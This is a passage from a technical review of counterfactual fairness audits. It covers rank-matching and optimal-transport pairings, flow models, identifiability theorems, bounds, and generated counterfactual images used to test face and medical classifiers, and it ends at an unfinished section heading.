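Statisticians reached the same formula in other ways. Quantile matching applies it directly. Optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups so as to minimise a total over the pairs, leads to it when that total is, for example, the sum of the squared distances between partners' scores. Suppose two applicants in group A = 0 score 0 and 1, and two in group A = 1 score 1 and 2. Pairing them in order gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas crossing the pairs gives 4 + 0 = 4. Uncrossing pairs never raises the total, so with a single feature, pairing by rank always minimises it.

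With several features, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map applies the formula to one feature at a time. It matches the first feature by rank. For the second, it finds the person's rank among members of their own group who have the same first feature, then takes the value at that rank among members of the other group whose first feature equals the counterpart's. It continues this way through the remaining features. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) adapts the map to a causal graph, so that it ranks a person on each feature only among people with matching values of that feature's direct causes.

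Like sequential transport, an autoregressive flow transforms the features in order and is increasing in each. Chen and Du use an earlier result that only one map of this form can carry one distribution with positive density everywhere to another. A perfectly fitted flow and sequential transport therefore produce the same counterparts if they use the same correct graph, so switching to transport doesn't test the same-rank assumption.

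### With several features, the order matters

Suppose the college records a maths score and a verbal score. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 in each group, but they are independent in group A = 0 and have a correlation of 0.6 in group A = 1. The college accepts anyone whose total exceeds 0.9. An applicant with A = 0 scores 1 in maths and 0 in verbal, for a total of 1, and is accepted.

| Method | Counterpart's maths | Counterpart's verbal | Total | Decision |
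|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths first | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | Accept |
| Verbal first | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Transport of both at once | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 | Accept |

The maths-first order keeps the applicant's maths score of 1 and assigns the average verbal score among people with that maths score, which is 0.6 in group A = 1. The verbal-first order keeps the verbal score of 0 and assigns a maths score one standard deviation above the average among people with that verbal score. That standard deviation is 0.8 in group A = 1. All three methods reproduce the distribution of group A = 1 exactly, but they give this applicant different scores. They would give the same scores if the correlation between maths and verbal were the same in both groups.

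Fernandes Machado and colleagues give a similar example with a logistic regression that scores one simulated person at 18.2%. The counterpart scores 61.4% if the first feature changes first, 56.3% if the second changes first, and 56.5% if both change together. Changing only the person's recorded group lowers the score to 7.6%, so the order in which the features change matters much less here than whether they change at all.

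A known causal graph determines the order in which the flow models the features. The German Credit audit by Javaloy and colleagues used only a partial graph, which grouped checking account, savings and housing in one block with no arrows between them. If these three features are related differently in men and women, the counterfactuals can depend on the arbitrary order chosen within the block, even though the audit changes only sex. An auditor can refit the flow with each of the six possible orders and count how many decisions change.

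Group averages don't depend on the order or on which counterpart each person is paired with. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared sequential transport, transport of all features at once and a quantile-regression method on Black students in the law-school data. The classifiers predicted whether a student's first-year grade would be above the median. With all three methods, replacing students with their White counterparts raised the average predicted probability by similar amounts, 0.37 to 0.38 for a classifier that used race and 0.18 to 0.19 for one that didn't. This agreement is no evidence that the individual counterparts are right, because it concerns only averages.

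Extending the theorem to several features at once is harder. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues trained a flow on single points from many ellipses, where the hidden noise was the lengths of the two axes, then used it to draw the rest of each ellipse, with an average error of 607%. They also prove a version for several dimensions that doesn't require monotonicity, but it needs a recorded variable that accounts for all the dependence between cause and noise. The proof differentiates with respect to the cause, so it doesn't cover a categorical attribute such as sex.

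### Where people might change places

In some applications the assumption follows from physics. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues simulated video streaming, where the cause is the bitrate the video player chooses, the effect is the resulting download speed, and the noise is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity means a faster download at every bitrate. When the bitrates were chosen randomly, the flow's mean squared error on counterfactuals was 4.1% of a standard simulator's.

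The noise in a fairness audit stands for everything other than group that affects a score, so it is not one known quantity. Suppose a test requires both reasoning and vocabulary, and vocabulary counts for more in one group because its members take the test in a second language. Two applicants with different strengths could then swap ranks if they both changed groups. The scores a person would get in the two groups would be imperfectly correlated, as in the models with r below 1.

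An attribute can help some people and harm others without violating the assumption. If scores are more spread out in group A = 1, joining it could raise high scores and lower low ones while everyone keeps their rank. The assumption fails when the same trait is an advantage in one group and a disadvantage in the other.

Interviewers might reward assertiveness in men and penalise it equally in women, so that the interview rating is U for men and −U for women, where U is a standard normal measure of assertiveness. Men and women then have identical distributions of ratings, so under the flow, changing a person's sex leaves their rating unchanged. A firm that hires everyone rated above 1 hires 16% of each sex, and the flip rate calculated from the flow is zero. In fact, a man rated 1.5 would have been rated −1.5 as a woman, and the true flip rate is 32%.

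*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* includes a synthetic experiment in which ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A correction that matched predictions by rank across each whole group left a quarter of the original unfairness in place. The researchers could measure this only because they had generated the data and so knew everyone's ability.

When a classifier accepts people above a threshold on a single feature, preserving ranks gives the lowest flip rate the data allow, as it did for the college, so any error is an underestimate. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a related result for binary variables. If no cause ever lowers its effect, the share of an outcome attributed to the exposure takes its lowest possible value. In these cases, a high flip rate is strong evidence of unfairness,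 but a low one could be due to the assumption. With several features or a more complicated rule, the assumption can make the flip rate too high or too low.

### A description of the world or a convention

One defence of the assumption is that it's approximately true. If a score mostly measures one ability, and group membership raises or lowers everyone's score without changing what the test rewards, people will roughly keep their order. This is plausible for some features, but the auditor has to justify it from knowledge of how each feature arises, because the scores can't provide evidence for it. The argument is weaker for a bank balance, which depends on income, family support, spending habits and luck, because each of these might work differently for men and women.

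The other defence treats the assumption as a convention about whom to compare. A woman at the 70th percentile of women should get the same decision as a man at the 70th percentile of men, even if she would not have held that rank as a man. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses ranks in this spirit to correct predicted grades, giving the same prediction to two students of the same ability who are equally strong relative to their own groups. As a convention, the assumption can't be false, but people can openly debate whether it is fair.

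But a convention can't support counterfactual fairness's distinctive claim that this particular person would have been treated differently. It can also add very little to a comparison of groups. With one score and one threshold, the flip rate under rank matching is the difference between the acceptance rates. The biased interviewers would pass the audit, since their ratings have the same distribution for men and women. With several features, the convention also requires an order for the features, and a causal graph can justify that order only if its arrows represent real causal relationships.

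The convention is easier to defend for most tabular audits, provided the auditor claims only what it can support. The data and the chosen comparison are enough to conclude that the college treats equally ranked applicants differently, but the auditor can conclude that a particular applicant would have got in only if the assumption is true.

### Exogenous isomorphism and non-monotone models

Two recent theorems clarify how much the assumption contributes. Chen and Du call two models exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and a separate invertible function hᵢ for each variable translates the noise of one model into the noise of the other. The translated noise must have the right distribution, and both models must compute the same value from matching noise:

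$$f_i^{(2)}\big(v,\, h_i(u_i)\big) = f_i^{(1)}(v,\, u_i)$$

Here v stands for the values of the variable's causes. Two models related in this way agree on every counterfactual, as the earlier account of flows explained. Chen and Du also prove that any two models which fit the same data must be related in this way if four conditions hold:

- The causal order is known.
- There are no hidden common causes.
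- The data have positive density everywhere.
- Each variable always rises with its own noise, or always falls with it, whatever the values of its causes.

This extends the one-variable theorem to whole models. It also covers variables that are lists of numbers, by putting the numbers in a fixed order and requiring each to be monotone in turn. As the maths and verbal scores show, a different order can produce a different counterpart from the same data.

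Another of their theorems replaces the monotonicity condition with a rule for converting a variable's value under one set of causes into its value under another. Given this rule, the data determine all the counterfactuals. This confirms that the rule is the only missing information, but the auditor has to supply it.

*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* allows a variable to rise with its noise in some contexts and fall in others, as in the interview example, provided the noise and the variable still determine each other within each context. In place of a fixed direction, it assumes that any other model that fits the data differs from the true one only by relabelling the noise in the same way in every context. It proves that this condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism and therefore determines every counterfactual.

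That condition is close to assuming the conclusion. Reversing the ranks in some contexts turns almost any model into an alternative that fits the data equally well. The paper's counterexample does this with Y = U and Y = sgn(X)·U, where U is normal and sgn(X) is 1 when X is positive and −1 when it's negative. This is another form of the interview example. The theorem can help an auditor only if something other than the data rules out such alternatives.

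The accompanying method learns a direction for each context. On synthetic data where the direction switches at a threshold, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model, and it found the right direction about 98% of the time. The fit alone can't identify the direction when the noise is symmetric, so this success must depend on other features of the data or the method. Skewed noise, for example, would produce a mirror-image distribution wherever the direction reversed. The other tests used simulated robots opening doors and pushing objects, where knowledge of physics can help predict when the direction should change. Auditors rarely have comparable knowledge of how sex or race affects a person's records.

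### Bounds over all pairings

An auditor who doesn't want to choose a pairing can report the range of results across all of them. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) uses a simple version of this approach. It keeps the features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, lets the affected features take any values, and finds the lowest and highest expected outcomes. The resulting bounds are easy to compute but can be very loose. For the earlier person with A = 0 who lacked a qualification, the method would give only the range 0 to 1 for the probability that their counterpart has it, while the data narrow this to between 2/7 and 5/7.

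*PC-Fairness* (2019) uses optimisation to find the narrowest possible range for the counterfactual effect. In the qualification example, the unknowns are the shares of the four types of applicant, which must add up to 100% and reproduce the observed rates in both groups. The method finds the largest and smallest counterfactual effects that such shares allow. If the data determine the effect, the two are equal. The method also handles effects that pass along only some of the paths in the causal graph.

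*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses random sampling instead of searching for extremes. It works with categorical data and allows hidden common causes. A hidden variable with a limited number of values is sufficient, for example 17 values for four binary variables. The algorithm repeatedly draws hidden values and equations that reproduce the records, computes the effect each time, and reports the range containing 95% of the results.

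The paper applies this to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Among women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior charges, being a man would have raised the probability of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. Among women with a felony charge and more than two prior charges, being a man would have lowered it by 2 to 41 points. The intervals for the other two combinations of charge type and number of prior charges included zero.

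The coding may partly explain why sex appears to harm some people and help others. In the assumed graph, sex affects the score only through other recorded variables, and the number of prior charges has just two categories. If a woman's category changes when she is modelled as a man, it can only move down from the higher one or up from the lower one. Any pairing that lets people swap ranks will therefore tend to produce effects in both directions. Models that preserve ranks are at the extreme of the range the data allow, and a 95% interval can exclude them.

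An auditor can establish unfairness from bounds more easily than fairness. The college's classifier is unfair under every pairing. But equal acceptance rates are compatible with a wide range of flip rates, so an auditor who accepted every pairing as possible could not conclude from equal acceptance rates that a classifier is fair.

### Redrawing part of the noise

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* avoids some of the pairing by redefining the counterpart. It divides a person's background into a part V, such as ability, which stays the same, and a part ε, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, which is drawn again. Abduction recovers V from the record, assuming that the features and group determine V exactly. The counterpart's features are then drawn from the distribution for people in the other group with the same V.

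Suppose the college also records aptitude, V, and scores follow X = A + V + ε, where V has variance 0.75 and ε has variance 0.25. An applicant with A = 0 has an aptitude of 0.3 and a score of 0.5, so their ε is 0.2. If the auditor keeps that ε, the counterpart with A = 1 scores 1.5 and the college accepts them. Redrawing ε instead gives the counterpart a score with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.5, and a 73% chance of acceptance. For a fair comparison, the auditor must also redraw ε for the applicant's actual group, which gives an 8% chance of acceptance.

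That 8% shows that the new definition preserves the distribution of outcomes but not the individual's actual outcome. The college rejected this applicant, yet setting their group to the value it already has can change the rejection to an acceptance. The simple check that an unchanged person should get an unchanged decision therefore no longer applies.

In return, the criterion becomes a comparison between real groups. Among people with the same V, predictions must have the same distribution whatever their protected attribute:

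$$P(\hat{Y} \le y \mid V = v,\, A = a) = P(\hat{Y} \le y \mid V = v,\, A = a')$$

This criterion is demographic parity conditional on V. It follows because the counterparts of people with a given V have the same distribution of features as the actual members of the other group with that V. The proof needs no assumption about how ε pairs across groups. On the law-school data, a correction based on this criterion left 0.9% of the original unfairness, while one that enforced only overall parity left 8.8%. The two corrections had almost the same prediction error.

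The result depends on what the auditor puts into V. The criterion is the same as the original when V contains everything about a person, because nothing is left to redraw, and it becomes ordinary demographic parity when V is empty. The paper treats a student's way of handling stress as noise, but it could equally be a lasting trait that a counterpart should share.

The pairing problem also remains for V. To say that a man and a woman have the same ability, an auditor needs a scale that means the same thing in both groups. The paper takes the rule for computing V as given, but if an auditor has to infer that rule from grades that sex or race also affects, several scales can again fit the data equally well.

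## Images and other high-dimensional inputs

A photograph or scan has thousands of pixels, too many to include individually in a causal graph. Researchers therefore split the model in two. A small structural causal model covers a few named attributes, such as age, sex and disease, and a neural network called a generator turns these attributes and additional noise into pixels. To build a counterfactual image, the auditor works out how the attributes would differ if the protected attribute were changed, then generates the image again from the new attributes and the original image's noise.

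### A causal model joined to an image generator

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, introduced this design. They tested it on handwritten digits altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Flows model thickness and brightness. A variational autoencoder renders the digit, because a flow over the image would have to carry out every step at full image size, which takes a lot of computing.

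The noise for the image has two parts. The encoder estimates z, a short list of numbers that describes the digit's overall look, and the rest of the noise holds whatever the decoder leaves unexplained in each pixel. Let μ(z, a) be the decoder's average image for attributes a. If the pixel variance is fixed, the counterpart of image x is

$$x' = x + \mu(z, a') - \mu(z, a)$$

The decoder supplies only the change, so the result keeps the original's fine detail even if the decoder's own images are blurry. When a′ equals a, the two terms cancel and the result is identical to the original.

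Pawlowski and colleagues wrote the program that altered the digits, so they could compute the true counterparts. When they increased the thickness by two units, the average pixel error was 17.6 for the full model, 31.8 for a model without the arrow from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 for one in which the attributes did not affect the image. They also applied the design to brain scans, for which no true counterparts exist. They suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate counterpart for a change of age, but there is no such substitute for a change of sex or race.

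Later systems mostly changed the generator. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and added an encoder to estimate the noise. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used a flow on X-rays compressed by an autoencoder. The flow is invertible, but inverting it cannot recover the detail lost in compression. Abduction can therefore be exact for continuous attributes, but for the image only if the flow works directly on pixels.

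Xing and colleagues adapt a generator trained on one collection of X-rays to another collection. Adapted using 5% of the second collection, the generator successfully changed the direction of the X-ray view in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch on the same images. This matters for audits in hospitals with few labelled scans.

### Rotating the noise

With a single feature, the same-rank assumption leaves only one possible counterpart. The noise behind an image is a long list of numbers, and such lists have no natural ranking, so the assumption can't single out a counterpart. Standard normal noise also keeps the same distribution under any rotation, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman used this to build models that produce the same data distribution but different counterfactuals.

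Suppose a generator fits a collection of faces perfectly, and two of its noise values control smile width and head tilt. A man with a wide smile and a level head has the noise (2, 0), and his counterpart is a woman with the same smile and head position. If the generator also rotated these two values by a quarter turn whenever it drew a woman, it would produce the same collection of women's faces, so no set of photographs could distinguish it from the original. But this man's noise would become (0, 2), and his counterpart would have a neutral mouth and a strongly tilted head.

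If the causal model included smiling as a named attribute, the rotation could no longer alter it, but it could still alter any attributes left out of the model. A greyscale image of 192 by 192 pixels has 36,864 noise values in a pixel-level flow, and a rotation of that many values has about 680 million free angles. An autoregressive flow would rule out rotations by putting the pixels in order, but that order has no causal meaning, and a different order can give a different counterpart, as with the maths and verbal scores.

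### Three checks without a true counterpart

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, derived three checks from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model:

- **Composition:** setting the attributes to the values they already have should return the original image.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original, provided the true image equation is invertible.
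- **Effectiveness:** the counterpart should show the requested attribute and keep the others. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the attributes, usually acts as the judge.

Xing and colleagues ran these checks on four generators. The table shows the results for changing the patient's sex in a chest X-ray. The errors are on the LPIPS scale, which approximates how different two images look to a person and is 0 for identical images.

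| Generator | Judge reads the requested sex | Judge reads the original fluid status | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Diffusion model | 74.3% | 85.4% | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Flow on pixels | 81.8% | 88.7% | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Flow on compressed images | 96.4% | 80.7% | 0.017 | 0.073 |

The second column of percentages matters most to someone auditing a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. If an edit to the patient's sex also removes the fluid, the classifier should change its answer, and the audit would wrongly count this as unfairness. The judge also makes mistakes on real scans, so not all of the shortfall from 100% is due to the generator.

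The generator with the rotated noise would pass all three checks. It is exactly invertible, so composition and reversibility hold at any angle. Its counterparts have the same distribution as real images with the requested attributes, so they also pass the judge's test of effectiveness. The checks can also miss a more ordinary fault. Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained a generator that often produced much the same face regardless of who was in the original photograph. Neither its effectiveness scores nor the measured distance between original and counterpart revealed this.

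### Choosing the pairing by optimal transport

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, exclude rotations by restricting the generator. For each setting of the attributes, the generator must carry the noise to the images with the smallest possible average squared distance. A theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991 guarantees, under mild conditions, that exactly one map does this and that it is the gradient of a convex function. Any such map T satisfies

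$$\langle T(u_1) - T(u_2),\; u_1 - u_2 \rangle \ge 0$$

The angle between a change in the noise and the resulting change in the image is therefore never more than 90 degrees. With one variable, this means that the variable never falls when its noise rises. With several variables, the inequality alone would allow a rotation of 30 degrees, but the convex function rules it out.

The "dynamic" version produces the same map with a velocity field, as in flow matching. To approximate this map, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues draw a batch of noise points and a batch of images, pair them to minimise the total squared distance, and train a network on the straight paths between each noise point and its paired image. All the images in a batch must have the same attributes. If a batch mixed bright scans of men with darker scans of women, the pairing would tend to match the men's scans with higher noise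 values. The noise would then contain information about sex, so the counterparts would be wrong.

Their theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that noise and image have the same number of dimensions, and that the densities are positive and bounded on convex regions. It also requires the true image-generating process to be an optimal-transport map. This last condition replaces the same-rank assumption, but it is harder to defend and cannot be tested from the images. There is a physical reason why more network capacity gives a faster download, but no obvious reason why a person's face as a man and as a woman should be related through least squared distances.

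The theorem also fixes the noise as uniform on a unit cube, and this choice affects the counterpart. For the applicant who scored 1 in maths and 0 in verbal, optimal transport from standard normal noise gives a counterpart with 0.95 in maths and 0.32 in verbal. Doubling the spread of the first noise term changes these scores to 0.98 and 0.42. Both versions fit both groups perfectly, so the data cannot determine which noise distribution to use, and the designer has to choose. Rescaling a noise term made no difference with an autoregressive flow. According to an appendix to the paper, going from image to noise and on to the counterpart preserves order in several dimensions only under a further condition.

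De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their continuous flow on the ellipse problem, on which an earlier flow had an average error of 607%. Theirs had an error of 0.76%, or 2.3% without optimal transport, so most of the improvement came from using a continuous flow. Optimal transport made a larger difference when the flow took only two steps, reducing the error from 33.6% to 1.06%, because it straightens the paths.

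They then changed sex, race, age and disease in chest X-rays. When they changed race, the judge's AUC for race (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing) was within 0.05 points of its value on real scans. The difference was 8.64 points for an earlier autoencoder. However, the flow did worse than the autoencoder on age, whichever attribute they changed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such scores "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity".

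### Inversion and abduction

Many recent systems take a large image generator trained by someone else and run it backwards to obtain noise for a photograph. Vishnubhatla and colleagues call this step inversion and distinguish it from abduction. Abduction uses a stated causal model to infer which noise values are compatible with the record, whereas inversion finds some input from which a generator approximately reproduces the image. The two coincide if the generator was trained as the image equation of the causal model. Noise obtained from a borrowed generator has no causal assumption behind it, even if the step is called abduction.

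Inversion may be unnecessary if it carries no guarantee, so they compared it with an editing method that skips it. At each step of this method, the network computes one velocity for the original attributes and another for the new ones, and the compressed image moves by the difference. If the attributes are unchanged, the difference is zero and the compressed image stays exactly the same. The table compares the two methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using the same borrowed generator for both. Effectiveness is an F1 score between 0 and 1, and distance is the LPIPS difference from the original photograph.

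| Attribute changed | Effectiveness, with inversion | Effectiveness, without | Distance, with inversion | Distance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

The method without inversion keeps the picture much closer to the original, though for baldness this is because it hardly made the edit. The borrowed generator seems to be part of the cause. When Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained a smaller generator on CelebA itself and gave both methods the same amount of computing, the method without inversion was more effective for all four attributes.

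They also edited brain scans from 91 people, using three slices from each, to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. Inversion achieved 82% of the requested enlargement, and the other method achieved 47%. Before any edit, the reproduced scan differed from the original by 0.051 with inversion and 0.022 with the other method. When they enlarged the ventricles and then restored them, the differences were 0.435 with inversion and 0.047 with the other method. Inversion produced unstable results on 15 of the 273 slices, and the other method on none.

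An audit can underestimate a classifier's sensitivity to the attribute if an edit makes only half the requested change, and overestimate it if an edit also alters the rest of the scan.

### Separating generator faults from classifier bias

If a generator slightly blurs every scan and the classifier treats blur as a sign of disease, decisions will flip between real scans and their counterfactuals, and an auditor may wrongly attribute the flips to the patient's sex. A null edit, which regenerates the scan with the patient's sex unchanged, exposes the problem. If 12% of decisions change after a null edit and 14% after a change of sex, the generator could account for most of the flips. Dash and colleagues control for this by comparing each counterfactual with a reconstruction of the original photograph instead of the photograph itself.

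As with tabular records, a null edit cannot test an exactly invertible flow. It also misses faults that appear only when the attribute changes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the sex of people in photographs with InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions. They noticed that it tended to remove make-up when altering feminine features. A classifier whose output depends on make-up would then appear to depend on sex.

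Classifiers with known behaviour provide a better control. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. From one classifier to the next, they made the diagnosis in the training data depend more strongly on whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back. Switching the view in the image changed 11% of predictions for the classifier with no planted bias and 47% for the most biased one. All ten had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so ordinary testing would have missed the difference. The 11% is a baseline for this generator, and a flip rate below it is little evidence of bias.

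Some researchers avoid generators. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a generated image can reflect what the generator learned about typical scans as much as the classifier's decision rule, so it instead edits the image using evidence from the classifier. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) uses adversarial images, which look like the original but contain small changes aimed at one attribute. These methods can reveal what a classifier responds to. However, they do not attempt to show how the person would have looked with a different protected attribute, so they cannot replace a counterfactual image in a test of counterfactual fairness.

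### Audits of face classifiers

Dash and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether CelebA's annotators had labelled a face "attractive", then changed hair and skin colour in up to 10,000 test images. They left sex out because they thought social perceptions of gender too inconsistent to support an unbiased causal graph. For comparison, they also mirrored and brightened the images. The table's last column is the signed average, in percentage points.

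| Change to the image | Decisions that flip | Flips towards "attractive" | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.9 |
| Brighter | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.1 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +1.8 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +15.8 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +16.4 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −2.0 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +7.3 |

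Brightening the image flips more decisions than any change to hair or skin, but equally often in each direction. With pale skin, nearly all of the flips go one way when the hair is black or brown. A flip rate of 18% is weak evidence of bias by itself, but the consistent direction makes it convincing. Dash and colleagues go too far in arguing that a classifier with a signed average of zero is counterfactually fair, because flips in opposite directions can cancel, as they do for the brightened images.

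They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on differences between each reconstruction and its counterpart. For black hair and pale skin, the signed average fell from 15.9 points to 3.2, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. As with the salary network, the same generator produced the counterparts for both training and testing.

Jung and colleagues did edit sex, but without a causal model of the attributes. They generated counterparts for 720 photographs from the face dataset CelebA and 632 from another, LFW. Five people discarded the unconvincing ones, which left 230 and 144. The edit changed a blond-hair classifier's decision for 10.3% of the remaining CelebA faces and a smile classifier's decision for 18.1% of the remaining LFW faces. The standard errors are about 2 and 3 percentage points because so few images remained, and the rates apply only to faces that the program could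 edit well.

A second panel judged that the edits preserved hair colour and smiling in 96% of the CelebA checks and 94% of the LFW checks. Some of the flips may therefore be correct, because the edit removed the smile.

Training the blond-hair classifier to give the same answer for both versions of a face cut its flip rate to 2.5%, but the largest gap between the sexes in its rates of right and wrong answers grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs but which their edits are meant to leave unchanged. A classifier can rely on hair length and still pass the audit, so the result depends on whether the auditor counts hair length as an effect of sex.

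### Audits of medical classifiers

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, tested whether chest X-ray classifiers respond to patients' self-reported race. Their diffusion model works on compressed scans, and an extra network removes information about race from them before the generator adds the new race value. For each of two hospital datasets, they trained 100 classifiers to detect five conditions and applied a statistical test to the predictions on the generated scans.

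The test flagged 96% of the strongly biased classifiers in both datasets and about 15% of the least biased. On synthetic data with known counterparts, the figures were 96% and 22%. The "least biased" group includes classifiers that respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, so some of these flags may be justified. For the real scans, the test and the score that sorts classifiers into biased and unbiased both depend on the same generator, so their agreement does not show that the generator changes race correctly. The percentages are shares of classifiers and do not measure how many patients would have received a different diagnosis.

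Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, examined their own generator much more closely. The generator has seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist dermatologists use for suspicious moles. At first, about 80% of the test images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. They traced this to the starting noise, and correcting the noise reduced the share to between 7% and 13%.

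The controls still did not isolate single features. Turning up the pigmentation control raised a separate evaluator's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the reading for a blue-whitish veil, another item on the checklist, by 7.2. The same control raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one large dataset. Because it changed more than pigmentation, an auditor could not attribute that increase to pigmentation alone.

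To test whether the audit could be trusted, Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each, and the audit identified the right feature every time. They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these could not learn to recognise melanoma, yet some still showed statistically significant responses. After adjustment for differences in scale, the melanoma classifiers' response to the pigmentation control was about four times as large as that of the shuffled-label classifiers, which is better evidence than the significance test. The audit used newly generated images, so it has no counterparts of real patients, and pigmentation is a medical feature of the mole, not a protected attribute. But anyone who audits a scan classifier by sex or race could use the same two control experiments.

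### Text

A person's true counterfactual text is the document they would have written had their sex or race been different, including any differences in subject, vocabulary or work history. Replacing "he" with "she" in a job application changes none of these, just as changing one column of a table leaves the others unchanged. Rahman and colleagues point to CEBaB, a benchmark of counterfactual texts for methods that estimate how a concept affects a language model. It contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. These reviews can be used to test whether a method correctly estimates the effect of such an edit, but not to determine how an applicant's letter would have differed had the applicant been of another sex or race.

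## Wrong or uncertain arrows in the causal graph

The college's model has an arrow from A to X, which makes an applicant's test score an effect of their group. Suppose an auditor draws the arrow the other way. In the reversed model, an applicant first gets a score from the combined distribution of both groups, then belongs to group A = 1 with a probability that rises with the score. If the groups are equally large, this probability is

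$$P(A = 1 \mid X = x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 0.5)}}$$

which is 50% for a score of 0.5 and 82% for a score of 2. The reversed model produces the same joint distribution of groups and scores as X = A + U, so both fit any set of records equally well. But changing an effect leaves its cause alone. Every applicant's counterpart now has the applicant's own score, and the flip rate falls from 34% in each group to zero.

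An experiment could settle the direction of the arrow between A and X, but not how scores pair up across groups. If a researcher assigned applicants to groups at random, the groups' scores would differ only if the arrow ran from A to X. Nobody can assign sex or race at random, but timing often rules out one direction. A test taken at 18 can't change a person's sex at birth, so the reversed arrow is implausible for attributes fixed at birth.

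The direction of arrows involving marital status is harder to determine, because marriage may change how many hours a person works, a steady income may make marriage more likely, and a census records both on the same day. The arrows among mediators, the variables that carry A's influence to other variables, are also open to dispute. Kusner and colleagues drew no arrow from a student's earlier grades to the LSAT score for the law-school data. *FairPFN* adds that arrow, and another from the LSAT to the first-year grade, because the events happen in that order.

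### Which errors show up in the fit

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent because each implies only that A and C are independent among people with the same B. The graph A → B ← C is not equivalent to them, because it makes A and C independent overall but usually dependent among people with the same B.

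Wrongly leaving out an arrow usually worsens the fit. Without an arrow between A and X, the college's flow has to give both groups the same distribution of scores. Its average log density on held-out applicants falls by about 0.11, which is detectable with a few hundred records. An unnecessary arrow does little harm in a large sample, since the flow can fit its effect as close to zero. A reversed arrow worsens the fit only if the new graph implies different independences.

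An auditor who supplies only a causal order loses even these checks, because the flow then lets every variable depend on all the earlier ones, which implies no independences. Javaloy and colleagues point out that a flow can match the same data in any fixed order. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three variables, T, X and Y, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. A linear model with normal noise fits perfectly in all six orders. Raising T by one unit for one person leaves Y unchanged in the three orders that put Y before T, raises it by 1/2 in the two orders that begin with T, and raises it by 1/3 in the order X, T, Y. An auditor who knows that T comes first therefore gets 1/2 from either of the two remaining orders.

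Restricting the form of the equations sometimes reveals the direction of an arrow. *Enabling Causal Discovery in Post-Nonlinear Models with Normalizing Flows* (2024) looks for a variable whose estimated noise is independent of all the other variables. That variable causes none of the others, so the method places it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats the search. The method needs the restriction because an unrestricted flow can make its noise terms independent in any order.

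### Flows with unknown or learned arrows

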